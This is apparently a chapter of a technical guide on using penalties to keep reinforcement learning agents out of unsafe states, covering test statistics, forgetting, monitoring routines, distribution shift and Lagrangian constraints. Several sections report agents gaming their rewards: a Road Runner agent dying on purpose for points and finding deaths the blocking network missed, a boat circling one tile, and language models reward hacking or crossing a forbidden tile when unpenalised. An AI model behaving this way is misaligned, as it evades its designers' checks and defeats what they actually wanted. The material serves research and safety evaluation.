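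The safety penalty doubled the vehicle's tracking error but raised the drone's by only 14%, which is well within the variation between runs. Yun and colleagues' method kept every episode safe with errors of 0.53 metres for the vehicle and 0.59 metres for the drone, so safety did not require the extra error. Unlike the penalty, however, their method needs a model of how the machine moves.

The large penalty did better on safety than two constrained methods, CPO and a Lagrangian version of SAC, both with a cost limit of zero. CPO kept 64% of the vehicle's episodes and 70% of the drone's safe, while the Lagrangian SAC kept 30% and 59% safe.

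The drone's 47.3% also shows why each seed needs its own point on the plot, since it is an average over very different agents. At least one of the ten agents violated the ceiling in every episode, and the 95% confidence interval for a typical agent ran from 7% to 90%. A designer who trains only one agent could get any of these results.

### What a test without violations proves

Suppose a finished agent completes 300 test episodes without a violation. If its true chance of a violation is p per episode, the probability of such a clean result is

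(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

An agent with a 1% chance of falling in each episode has about a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without a fall. A test of 300 episodes with no falls therefore rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but an agent that falls once in every 150 episodes on average would still pass it 13% of the time. For any test with no falls, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of episodes.

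| Episodes without a violation | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

Comparing two penalties takes even more testing. The designer needs about 2,300 episodes for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 2% violation rate.

The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent. In a deterministic game with a fixed start, 300 episodes of the same policy are identical, so they provide no more evidence than one. Sticky actions or random starting positions make the episodes differ, and the test should use the same sources of randomness that the agent will face in use.

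A test with no violations also applies only to the network tested. Each of Yun and colleagues' ten vehicle agents with the large penalty completed 1,000 episodes safely, so the violation rate for any one of them is plausibly below about 0.3%. But a designer who trains a new agent with the same penalty is relying on the training method, and the sample for judging that method is ten agents, not 10,000 episodes. Ten safe agents out of ten are still consistent with a method that produces an unsafe agent up to 26% of the time.

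The episodes used to choose an agent shouldn't count towards its final test. If a designer saves 20 versions of an agent that falls in 10% of episodes, about seven will get through a ten-episode test without falling, just by luck. Yun and colleagues used short tests of ten episodes during training to pick the best version of each network, then ran the 1,000 episodes separately.

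## Checking that the agent keeps avoiding unsafe states

A test result with no violations applies only to the agent at that point in its training. If the agent keeps learning, it can start falling into pits it has long avoided. This failure differs from never having learned to avoid the pits, and it needs different remedies.

### Learning from the first falls

An agent without prior knowledge or a model of its environment has to fall before it can learn from a penalty, although Saunders and colleagues point out that a similar mistake can be enough.

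If an agent stores its value estimates in a table, one fall can be enough to teach it not to step into a pit from a given square. Suppose the agent stands at the edge and values stepping off at 5 points and stopping at 4. With a step size of 0.1, a fall with an outcome of −15 lowers the value of stepping off from 5 to 3, so the agent now prefers to stop. But the table has a separate entry for every square, so the agent has to learn this again at each square along the edge.

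A neural network can apply what it learned at one pit to others that look similar, but each update is small, so the agent usually has to fall many times before it learns to avoid them. In the Pong experiment described below, the agent attempted the forbidden move about 120 times in the first four hours, while a person watched and blocked each attempt. The agent took about 200,000 frames to learn to avoid the move.

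In an emulator, the designer mainly has to make sure that the agent meets every hazard often enough. Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent in Space Invaders to stop shooting its own barriers. After a person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that a person would have had to watch for 70 hours to collect examples at all three barriers. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. A designer can do the same for pits by starting some episodes from saved positions near each edge.

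Where real falls would cause damage, the agent can learn from examples instead. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) give the agent a few image sequences that lead to danger. A memory network compares these with what the agent currently sees, and the agent receives a negative reward that grows with the similarity. The researchers report that, in a simulated walk along a pavement, the agent learned to avoid states that end the episode without having to enter them first. But someone has to supply the examples, and the agent's caution depends on the threshold at which the negative reward switches on.

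### How a replay buffer loses its falls

Once the agent avoids a pit, it stops collecting new examples of falling. The deep Q-network that Saunders and colleagues used had a replay buffer of 1,000,000 steps and trained on batches of 32. If such an agent falls once in every 100,000 steps, the buffer holds about 10 falls. The chance that a batch contains one is about

32 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00032,

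or once in about 3,100 batches. All the other batches adjust the same network to fit other situations.

As the agent improves, it has fewer falls to learn from. At one fall per million steps, a million-step buffer holds one fall on average and, if falls happen at random, none 37% of the time.

A table would keep the low value of stepping off the edge until the agent tried it again, but in a network, updates for other screens can change that value because the weights are shared. If the safe action at the edge is worth 5 and stepping off is worth −15, the agent steps off once their estimates drift by more than 20 points relative to each other. A larger penalty widens the gap between the estimates and may delay the next fall, but it doesn't add falls to the replay buffer.

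Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, say this is why large negative rewards do not solve the problem for a deep Q-network. They add that a buffer that keeps every example would not solve it either, because falls would make up an ever smaller share.

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect in a parking simulator. They trained agents on four types of parking space in turn, for 500,000 steps each. A SAC agent with a buffer of 1,000,000 steps kept its skill at the first type until about step 1,250,000 and then began to lose it. By then, new experience had overwritten half of the examples from the first task, and the rest made up a quarter of the buffer. A PPO agent, which discards its experience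 after each round of updates, lost the skill as soon as the task changed.

When the researchers mixed the four tasks at random, the agents did about as well on each as agents trained on that task alone. The networks were therefore large enough to retain all four skills, and forgot a skill only when they stopped receiving new examples of it. A complete parking manoeuvre is probably harder to retain than the habit of stopping at an edge, but the SAC agent began to forget with about 250,000 relevant examples still in its buffer, so 10 falls may not do much to prevent forgetting.

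### Large penalties in three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tested in 2017 whether a penalty alone could stop violations. They chose one unsafe outcome in each of three games:

- **Pong:** the agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen. This does no harm in the ordinary game, but it makes a simple test.
- **Space Invaders:** the agent shoots its own defensive barriers.
- **Road Runner:** the agent loses a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

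In all three games, the agent can prevent the violation by changing its action at the last moment. The Space Invaders agent was a version of the deep Q-network. The agent in the other two games was A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy directly from its most recent steps, without a replay buffer.

At first, a person blocked every violation. The penalty-only agent then continued without blocking and received a negative reward for each violation. The penalty exceeded the best return the agent could achieve by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 points in Road Runner, so the agent could never gain more from a violation than it lost. In Space Invaders, reward clipping limited the penalty to 1.

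Agents with neither a penalty nor blocking committed more than 10,000 violations in each game. The penalised agents committed far fewer but never stopped, and their violation rates did not appear to be approaching zero.

The Space Invaders result gives little evidence about forgetting, because the clipped penalty was too small and the agent still chose 1% of its actions at random at the end of training. In Road Runner, the agent sometimes got stuck for a while with a policy that made it die quickly. The researchers looked for the cause only in Pong.

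### Why the Pong agent kept trying

The Pong violations had two likely explanations. A3C samples its actions from probabilities that the network produces, so it might occasionally pick a bad action by chance. Alternatively, continued training might change the network until the bad action looked good again.

To separate these, Saunders and colleagues measured how often the agent attempted a violation under four conditions. The agent's violations were blocked, so the figures count attempts, not entries into the forbidden zone.

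| Attempts per episode | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions at random from its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Chance is probably not the main cause, because while the agent was still learning, it made more than six times as many attempts when it always took its most probable action. Switching off learning reduced the attempts in both rows, as expected if the agent had been forgetting. A rate of 0.003 remained, so chance may account for about a quarter of the ordinary rate of 0.012.

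The researchers don't explain why the rate rose to 0.079. One possibility is that an agent that chooses at random sometimes tries the bad action while its probability is still low, so the penalty corrects the network early. An agent that always takes the most probable action isn't penalised for the bad action until it has become the most probable one.

The network's output supports the same conclusion. After the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing the forbidden action kept fluctuating between about one in a billion and three in ten.

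This is good evidence that continued learning caused most of the attempts, but it comes from one algorithm and one simple hazard. It also doesn't show that a shortage of recent violations was the reason, since training can make a network's choices unstable in other ways. A direct test would have been to add old violations to the training data and check whether the attempts stopped.

### What happened when violations were blocked

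In the same study, another set of agents remained under supervision throughout. A person blocked dangerous actions for the first 4.5 hours, and then a neural network trained on that person's decisions took over. The agents received a penalty for each blocked action, so they could learn from dangerous actions without carrying them out.

| Game | Penalty only | Penalty and blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Violations continued | None |
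| Space Invaders | Violations continued | None |
| Road Runner | Violations continued | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with neither |

The blocked agents also seemed to learn faster and scored much better than the penalty-only agents. In Pong, the same blocking network stopped every violation by other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

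Blocking did not stop the agent from forgetting the hazard, since the Pong attempts in the earlier table came from a blocked agent. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (*SafeAdapt*, 2026) warn that shields may mask forgetting for this reason. If the designer counts only completed violations, a blocked agent that has forgotten the hazard looks the same as one that remembers it.

The main obstacle was human time. The person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and about one observation in 166 was an attempted violation, so collecting 120 examples took about four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid the zone and attempted a violation only once in 100,000 observations, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The researchers estimated that collecting examples of falls from ledges in Montezuma's Revenge would take at least a year.

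### A model that remembers danger

Lipton and colleagues first released their paper in 2016, before the Pong experiment. They demonstrate the problem in Adventure Seeker, a game they designed. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1, and starts each episode between 0.25 and 0.75. Each action moves the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so standing higher earns more, but the player falls off after going past either end.

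A good policy is to climb nearly to the top and step back whenever the edge gets too near. A deep Q-network learned such a policy quickly. With further training, it started moving right all the time, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 steps. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward, which rises all the way to the edge.

They found a similar problem in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the deep Q-network settled at a constant failure rate.

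A second network, the danger model, estimates the probability F(s) that a violation will follow state s within a fixed number of steps. After each violation, the agent stores the states that led up to it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. It never deletes the danger states. The danger model trains on equal numbers from each buffer, so half of its examples are danger states even if the agent hasn't had a violation for a million steps.

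The agent then subtracts the estimated danger from its learning target:

target = r + γ max Q(s',a') − λF(s').

λ sets the strength of the fear penalty, just as P sets the strength of an ordinary penalty. If the violation ends the episode, the target is r − λ. The agent therefore receives a penalty for approaching danger as well as for the violation itself, and the danger model can keep supplying that penalty after the original falls have left the replay buffer.

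How well the agent avoids unsafe states depends on how many steps the danger model looks ahead. In Adventure Seeker, five steps were enough, and with λ at 40 every agent stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, five steps before a failure was often too late to save the pole. Some agents survived for millions of steps, but others failed many times. With the range extended to 20 steps, the agents did far better than ordinary deep Q-networks.

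These comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from remembering. The ordinary deep Q-networks had no explicit penalty for a violation, while the other agents subtracted λ at the violation and also received warnings beforehand. Testing an agent with the same penalty but no danger model would have separated the two effects.

### How much reward the fear can cost

Lipton and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much reward the agent loses by learning from the altered target. They assume that the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, that the danger model is accurate, and that the best policy for the original task spends at most a small fraction ε of its time in danger states.

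Under the altered reward, that policy loses at most λε per step on average. The best policy for the altered reward must do at least as well. Its score on the original task can only be higher than its altered score, because the fear term never adds reward. The agent therefore loses at most

λε

per step on the original task.

With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step, on a scale where the largest possible reward is 1. With λ at 40, it could be as large as 0.4. The bound is no use if the only route to the goal runs along a ledge. For example, if the best policy spends 30% of its time near the edge and λ is 5, the bound is 1.5 per step, which is more than the largest possible reward.

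A second theorem shows that the loss caused by errors in the danger model shrinks as the model is trained on more examples. Neither theorem bounds the number of violations.

The Atari results show why this check matters. The experiments counted every lost life as a violation, gave five steps of warning and set λ to 0.5. Agents with the danger model scored higher than ordinary deep Q-networks in Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway. They also died less often in Asteroids, but their death rate in Seaquest was about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have found a way to trade lives for points. This is plausible because, with such a small λ, a danger model that reacts only in the last five steps subtracts a total of about 3 points per death.

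### Replaying the falls more often

A simpler approach keeps the single network and samples violations from the replay buffer more often. Lipton and colleagues tried this and report, without giving figures, that it did no better than the ordinary deep Q-network. They conclude that the agent needs a warning zone around the violation. Their Cart-Pole results support this, because the last step before the pole falls comes too late for a better choice to help.

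Replaying falls more often can also distort the agent's estimate of risk. If a jump fails one time in ten but half of its replayed examples are failures, the agent will value the jump as if it failed half the time. A designer who tries this method should also store safe jumps from the same place and replay both in their original proportions. The calculation for the buffer of 1,000,000 steps is a good reason to test the method again, since one brief negative result does not rule it out.

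### Tests with newer algorithms

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Pong test, with a fixed Atari game and a penalty for unsafe states, on current algorithms, so it is unclear how often a newer agent would forget in that setting. Recent studies suggest that the problem remains, but most of these studies changed the task during training.

Anisimov and colleagues ran the test most similar to avoiding a pit. They used Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, and trained ten PPO agents that avoided every hole on one map. They then trained the agents further on a map with the holes in different places. All ten learned the new map, but only one still avoided the holes on the old map.

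The agents still chose a safe action in 88% of the old map's squares next to a hole. But one wrong choice on its route is enough to make an agent fall, so the average across these squares can be high even for an agent that falls every time.

Anisimov and colleagues also tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. With EWC, six of the ten agents stayed safe on the old map. Their own method kept all ten safe. It calculates a range for each weight within which the agent provably chooses a safe action in every listed state, then keeps the weights within those ranges during training. The method requires a complete list of unsafe actions, which is practical for a small grid but not for Atari screens. All of these agents were rewarded for reaching the goal, but none were penalised for falling.

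Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) did test a penalty in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. A simulated robot arm had to close a tap, press a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The rule about the mug never changed, but violations by CPO, one of the constrained methods mentioned earlier, rose sharply when the task switched from the tap to the button. They rose again when the agent later returned to the button.

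An agent with both a penalty in the reward and EWC showed no such rise. However, it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, and an arm that rarely completes its task may have fewer chances to knock over the mug. The study did not include an agent with only the penalty, so it can't show which of the two prevented the rise.

In the same study, the researchers also tested a simulated running robot with the penalty moved from the reward to the training loss, the quantity that the network's updates try to reduce. Violations were about 16 times as high. The researchers suggest that the penalty was too weak, but the results match those of the agent with no penalty to the last digit, so it probably had no effect. A designer who sees persistent violations should check that the penalty is reaching the agent before blaming forgetting.

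Long training does not always cause forgetting. *ASH* (2026) describes an agent that learned to play Pokémon Emerald. When the researchers restarted the game with the final agent, it passed the early stages faster than it had the first time. They measured its progress but not whether it still avoided particular hazards.

An agent can also forget when its task stays the same. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, report forgetting in every type of deep learning they tested, including reinforcement learning. They also cite earlier work in which a few updates changed an agent's preferred action in a large share of situations. In a fixed game, the agent's training data changes as it improves, because it reaches new screens and stops falling into old pits.

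### A monitoring routine

The designer can look for forgetting with a few additions to the training program:

1. Save the game at the edge of every pit, and again several decisions earlier. Load these positions at regular intervals during training and run the agent from each one with learning switched off. Report each pit separately.
2. At each edge, record the difference between the estimated values of the best safe action and the action that leads to a fall. If the difference shrinks, the agent may be forgetting before it has actually fallen. For an agent that produces probabilities, record the probability of the fatal action.
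3. Plot violations per 100,000 steps as well as the running total. A steady rate late in training means that the agent is still falling, even if the total looks small next to that of an unpenalised agent. If a shield blocks some actions, count the attempts.
4. Keep training and testing after the score levels off, for long enough to overwrite the replay buffer at least twice. With a buffer of 1,000,000 steps, that means another 2,000,000 decisions. An agent tested earlier may still be learning from falls that the buffer is about to lose.
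5. Test often. If the agent is in a forgetful state for 2% of its training, 50 tests at random times have a 36% chance of missing it. The edge tests take only a few seconds of play each, so the designer can run them far more often than full episodes.
6. Save a copy of the network at each test, and choose the final agent from the copies that passed. The most recent copy is not necessarily the safest. In Pong, the probability of the forbidden action reached 0.3 at times, and freezing the network at such a moment would have preserved the fault.
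7. Switch off learning and random exploration before using the agent, and test that exact network on new episodes. If the agent has to learn something new later, train a copy and put it through all the old edge tests before it replaces the frozen version.

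## Looking for loopholes, missed hazards and failures on new levels

An agent that retains what it learned from the penalty can still be unsafe. It may find a violation whose reward exceeds its penalty, cause harm that the designer didn't list as a violation, or fall into the first pit on a new level. The violation count often looks normal in all three cases, so the designer also has to check other records.

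### Dying for points in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues describe a known exploit in which the agent dies at a precise moment on Level 1 so it can replay part of the level. It earns more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. An agent that keeps returning to Level 1 gets little practice on Level 2.

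A penalty on death removes the incentive if it is larger than the gain from dying. Suppose the replay is worth 1,000 points, and the agent would earn 300 on Level 2 in the same time. Suppose also that the life it gives up would have brought in another 200 points later. Ignoring discounting, dying gains the agent

1,000 − 300 − 200 = 500 points,

so P has to be above 500. If the agent learns to earn 900 points on Level 2 in that time, dying loses it 100 points even without a penalty. A penalty may therefore improve the final task score, by keeping the agent on Level 2 long enough to learn it.

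A designer rarely knows these amounts in advance, but if the penalty is larger than the best possible return, as Saunders and colleagues' was, the agent never gains by dying.

The penalty only works on deaths the detector catches. With a penalty P of 15,000 and a gain of 500 points from dying, a detector that misses deaths at random only has to catch more than one in 30 for the penalty to outweigh the gain on average. But if it always misses one kind of death, the agent still gains 500 points from each death of that kind, however large P is.

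A detector's past accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose it caught 990 of the last 1,000 deaths, and the ten it missed all had the same cause. An agent that happens to die this way avoids the penalty and gets more reward, so it learns to do it again. Soon the detector, which used to catch 99% of deaths, misses most of them.

An agent trained by Saunders and colleagues found a loophole in an early version of the network that blocked dangerous actions. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found a way of dying that the network did not detect, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no supervision. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the network's 20,000 training frames and then retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

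That network had to recognise a death before it happened, which is harder than what a penalty requires. A designer who only wants to penalise deaths can use the life counter instead.

To find a loophole of this kind, the designer can plot deaths and task score on the same graph. If both rise together, the agent may be gaining from its deaths, and recordings should then show it dying repeatedly in the same place. The Road Runner agent's death rate also jumped a few times before it found the new exploit, but its reward fell at those times, which suggests those deaths were ordinary mistakes.

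Some loopholes involve no violation. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small grid games with a hidden score for what the designer wanted, separate from the agent's reward. In one game, a boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile moving clockwise. The designer wants it to complete laps, but it can earn just as much by moving back and forth over one tile.

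Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these games to language models. In one boat race, GPT-5-mini alternated between the same two squares after step 36, according to the log of its positions. A plot of position against time makes this obvious, though the total reward would not have revealed it.

### Harm that the penalty does not cover

A penalty deters the agent only from states the designer has listed as unsafe. In Space Invaders, for example, an agent penalised only for losing lives can shoot its own barriers without penalty.

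Leike and colleagues test this with a game in which a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a longer route and push it to the right, where the agent can still move it back. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. The hidden score also deducts 10 points for leaving the box in a corner, or 5 for leaving it against a wall.

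The researchers trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, a successor to the deep Q-network. Both learned to collect a high reward and ignored whether they could move the box back, because the longer route only lowered their reward. If the designer had included the 10-point deduction in the reward, the agents would have gained by taking up to nine extra steps to leave the box free. The penalty would have been easy to set, but the designer had to think of the box first. According to DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems*, the purpose of the test is for the agent to avoid such harm without a separate negative reward for every bad outcome.

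Language models made the same mistake in 2026, without any training on the game. The difference between their reward and hidden score was close to the maximum, although Çağatan and Zhao do not treat it as large. The penalty for one box is at most 10 points, and the average difference was 6.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 9.5 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The models must therefore have left the box stuck in at least 64% and 95% of episodes respectively. The instructions did not mention the box, so the models had to infer that it might matter.

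In another game, whether an agent avoids an unlisted hazard depends on what else it has learned. A robot has to cross an island without entering the water, which ends the episode. In DeepMind's published code, *ai safety gridworlds*, the 50-point deduction for entering the water applies only to the hidden score. An agent that knows how to reach the goal still has a reason to avoid the water, because falling in forfeits the goal reward. Leike and colleagues' agents learned to reach the goal, though they entered the water more than 100 times while learning. Most of the language models that Çağatan and Zhao trained instead learned to walk into the water, which stopped the penalty for each step.

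Penalising one hazard can also push the agent towards another. Suppose two equally long routes lead to a goal worth 20 points. One has a 10% chance of a fall into a pit, the other has a 20% chance of a fatal scorpion sting, and either death ends the episode. Without a penalty, the pit route scores 2 points more on average. If the designer penalises only falls, the scorpion route becomes better once the penalty P exceeds 20. With P at 40, the agent learns to take the scorpion route, so the log shows no falls even though the risk of dying has doubled.

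The violation log covers only the listed hazards, so it can't show whether the agent is causing other harm. The designer can record other events without penalising them, such as lives lost, points lost and objects destroyed, and check whether any become more common as the penalty P rises. The designer can also look for harm that nobody thought to record by comparing the objects on the screen at the end of an episode with those at the end of a run where the agent did nothing.

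Leike and colleagues discuss turning that comparison into a general penalty, so that the agent loses points for changing anything. The designer would not need to list hazards, but the result would depend on how they measure change. The penalty is also suitable only if doing nothing leads to an acceptable outcome. Otherwise the agent may avoid its task, or complete it and then undo the result. Leike and colleagues also consider penalising only irreversible changes, but say this needs more research.

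### Penalising cheating by language models

Language models can also earn reward by cheating, and Çağatan and Zhao tested a penalty for one simple form of it. In another of the grid games, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. A model that crosses it loses 30 points of reward in a random half of the episodes and nothing in the rest, and the screen shows which kind of episode it is. A hidden score deducts the 30 points in both kinds. They trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on the reward alone. The largest reached a reward of about 40, close to the maximum, but a hidden score of only about 25. Crossing the tile in every unpenalised episode would produce that difference of 15, and the high reward suggests that the model mostly avoided the tile when the penalty applied. Two of the three runs with the next largest model had the same difference but a reward of only about 25,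 so they probably crossed the tile in both kinds of episode. The penalty therefore seems to have worked on the largest model, but only in the episodes where it applied. This was a toy game with fairly small models, so it is weak evidence of how well penalties for cheating work when developers train commercial models.

### When the lava moves

An agent can also avoid every hazard during training and then fail when the level changes. Leike and colleagues test this with a narrow bridge across a lake of lava. The agent trains on one layout, then is tested with the bridge randomly moved one square up or down. It loses 1 point per step, gains 50 for reaching the goal, and loses 50 for entering the lava, which ends the episode.

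The researchers trained both agents for 1 million steps, with 20 random seeds each, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. On the new layouts, Rainbow scored −72.5 on average and A2C scored −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended.

These averages do not show how often the agents entered the lava. An agent that walks into it on the second step scores −52, while one that avoids it but bumps into a wall for all 100 steps scores −100. If none of the agents reached the goal and those that entered the lava did so quickly, Rainbow ran out of time in roughly 40% of episodes and A2C in about half. The agent with the worse score may therefore have entered the lava less often.

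Training on a single layout probably explains the failure. An agent can avoid the lava by looking for red squares, or by memorising a sequence of moves that misses them. During training, both methods earn the same reward and neither incurs the penalty, so raising P does not favour the first. Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* is a version of this game with two layouts, so a designer can train on one and test on the other.

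Language models also do badly in this game, but for a different reason. The four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested, without training on any layout, averaged between −54.67 and −6.54, while a good score is about 40. In one episode, GPT-5-mini went round the lava and reached the goal. In another, it identified the lava correctly but got its own position wrong, so it mistook the lava square above it for a gap and moved into it.

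### Training on more levels

The obvious remedy is to train on many layouts, so that memorising one no longer works. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this helps. Each grid was five squares by five, with one lava square and one goal in different places each time. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for entering the lava and received nothing if it ran out of time.

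Deep Q-networks trained on 1,000 grids still entered lava on some unseen ones. A larger penalty would probably not have helped much, because agents that performed perfectly on their training grids could still fail on new ones. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained on 10,000 similar grids generalised perfectly, although that work did not measure safety.

Two additions reduced lava deaths. One was averaging the Q-values of nine separately trained networks, so that a single network's mistake was less likely to decide the action. The other was a classifier that learned from past violations and blocked actions it classified as dangerous. With more than 100 training grids, agents with the classifier solved fewer new grids than ordinary agents, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe actions.

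Neither of the averaging methods the researchers tried did much to reduce lava deaths on new levels of CoinRun, a platform game that generates its levels automatically. They removed every hazard except lava, trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of levels, ranging in size from 10 to 200, and combined the five agents' choices. They suspect the methods made little difference because the fatal decision comes earlier in CoinRun. In the grids, an agent enters the lava one step after its mistake, but in CoinRun it jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and it can't change course in the air.

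The rewards may also have contributed. In CoinRun, the agent gained 5 points for reaching the coin and lost 5 for touching lava or running out of time, although Kenton and colleagues considered only the lava unsafe. Ignoring discounting, any jump with a chance of reaching the coin was therefore better than standing still. The experiment shows that agents can fail on new levels, but it is a weak test of a penalty meant to make touching lava worse than running out of time.

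The five agents were still useful as a warning system. When they had trained on only 10 levels, disagreement between their value estimates helped predict a lava death one step ahead. It was less useful for predicting deaths further ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels. One step of warning is usually too little for a jump, but the designer can use the disagreement to decide which recordings to watch first.

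No results from 2025 or 2026 appear to show how well penalties carry over to new levels in automatically generated games. The closest is *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained agents with obstacles and goals near the centre of the area and then tested them on different arrangements. It reports that the agents could adapt to the new tasks while keeping total cost within a limit. But these agents learn where the obstacles are from the costs they incur during the test, so they may have to hit some before avoiding them. That would be acceptable in a game, but not where the first violation does serious damage.

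### A test on new levels

1. Set some levels aside before training, and don't use them to choose P. If the game has too few levels, make new ones, for instance by moving a pit in a JAXtari version.
2. Change one thing at a time. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a grid with penalised obstacles, moving the agent's starting position in one test and making the obstacles move in another. If an agent falls only when the pit is in a new place, it has probably memorised the old position.
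3. Record time-outs as well as falls and completed levels, because an agent that stops at an unfamiliar pit has failed the task but not the safety test.
4. Test many levels instead of replaying a few. The confidence limit for a test without falls now depends mainly on the number of levels, so playing each one ten more times does little to lower it.
5. Train separate agents on 10, 100 and 1,000 levels, and compare their falls on the levels set aside. If falls keep decreasing, more training levels will probably help. If they level off above zero, the agent needs a different remedy.
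6. Watch recordings of the same agent on two layouts side by side. If it makes the same moves on both until it falls, it is not reacting to the pit.

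## Deciding when a penalty is not enough

A better safety test, a larger penalty or more training levels can fix many of the failures in the previous sections. Some problems remain because a penalty only subtracts reward for each violation. The designer may want an accident rate that no penalty size produces, or may be unable to accept the falls the agent needs to learn from the penalty.

### What no fixed penalty can express

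Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. A risky action earns 10 points and causes one violation, while a safe action earns nothing and causes no violation. The designer accepts at most 0.3 violations per episode on average. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, it averages 10p points and p violations per episode. The best policy within the limit therefore takes the risky action 30% of the time and averages 3 points.

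With a fixed penalty P, the agent's average reward is

(10 − P) × p.

As in the two-route example, the best policy therefore always takes the risk if P is below 10 and never takes it if P is above 10. At exactly 10, every value of p is equally good, so the reward doesn't favour 30% over any other value.

The problem is smaller in a game with many different hazards. Suppose each episode has ten pits, entering a pit counts as one violation, and the pits contain one gem each, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points. If the limit is three violations, a penalty of 7.5 points per violation works, because the agent enters only the three pits with the most valuable gems. But the designer has to know the gem values or find the penalty by trial and error.

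Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar result for a problem outside reinforcement learning. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so that cos x is as small as possible while sin x stays within a limit. With a limit of 0.8, the smallest achievable value of cos x is 0.6. A penalty with a fixed weight c replaces the limit with an extra term, so the task becomes minimising cos x + c sin x. When c is below 1, the solution is x = π/2, which breaks the limit. When c is above 1, the solution is x = 0, where sin x is 0, well within the limit, but cos x is 1. When c is exactly 1, both of these points are solutions, but the point where cos x is 0.6 is not.

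### A penalty that adjusts itself

Instead of choosing a penalty, the designer can choose a cost limit d, the highest acceptable average number of violations per episode. The training program then adjusts the penalty after each batch of episodes. The adjustable penalty is called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).

Here J_c is the average number of violations per episode in the latest batch, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose λ is 2, η is 0.5, d is 0.2, and the agent averaged one violation per episode. The new penalty is 2 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4. If the agent had averaged none, the penalty would have fallen to 1.9. The maximum in the formula keeps λ from going below zero, because a negative λ would reward violations.

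The agent still learns from its reward minus the penalty, so the learning algorithm can stay the same. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the case where η is zero. But a deep Q-network's replay buffer needs to change, because rewards calculated with an old value of λ soon become outdated. The program should store the clipped score and the number of violations separately, and calculate the reward when it draws each example.

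In the 30% example, suppose that λ starts at 0, η is 1, and the agent immediately switches to the best policy for the current penalty. At first it takes the risk every time, so λ rises by 0.7 per update and passes 10 after 15 updates. The agent then stops taking the risk, and λ falls by 0.3 per update until it drops below 10 and the agent starts again. In the long run, the agent takes the risk in 30% of updates, so its average over training meets the limit. But at any moment it either always takes the risk or never does, and freezing the agent keeps whichever policy it has at the time.

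A real agent changes its policy gradually, so the multiplier λ can keep rising while the agent is still responding to earlier increases. Belouadah and colleagues say this leads to unsafe behaviour while the multiplier is too small, then excessive caution once it is too large. Their method, CSPO, adds a temporary extra penalty only while violations exceed the limit. They report that it earned higher returns within the limit than other multiplier and penalty methods. In the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues' multiplier method reached the right answer at every limit they tested, provided that a controller damped the multiplier's swings strongly enough.

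Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, prove that for a similar update, the measured violations, averaged over N updates, exceed the limit by at most an amount proportional to 1/N, as long as λ never reaches its upper cap. They note that this doesn't guarantee that any particular policy or episode stays within the limit.

### When the limit is zero

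If the designer won't tolerate a hazard at all and sets d to 0, J_c − d can't be negative, so λ rises after every batch with a violation and never falls. The multiplier then becomes a large penalty that the algorithm sets automatically.

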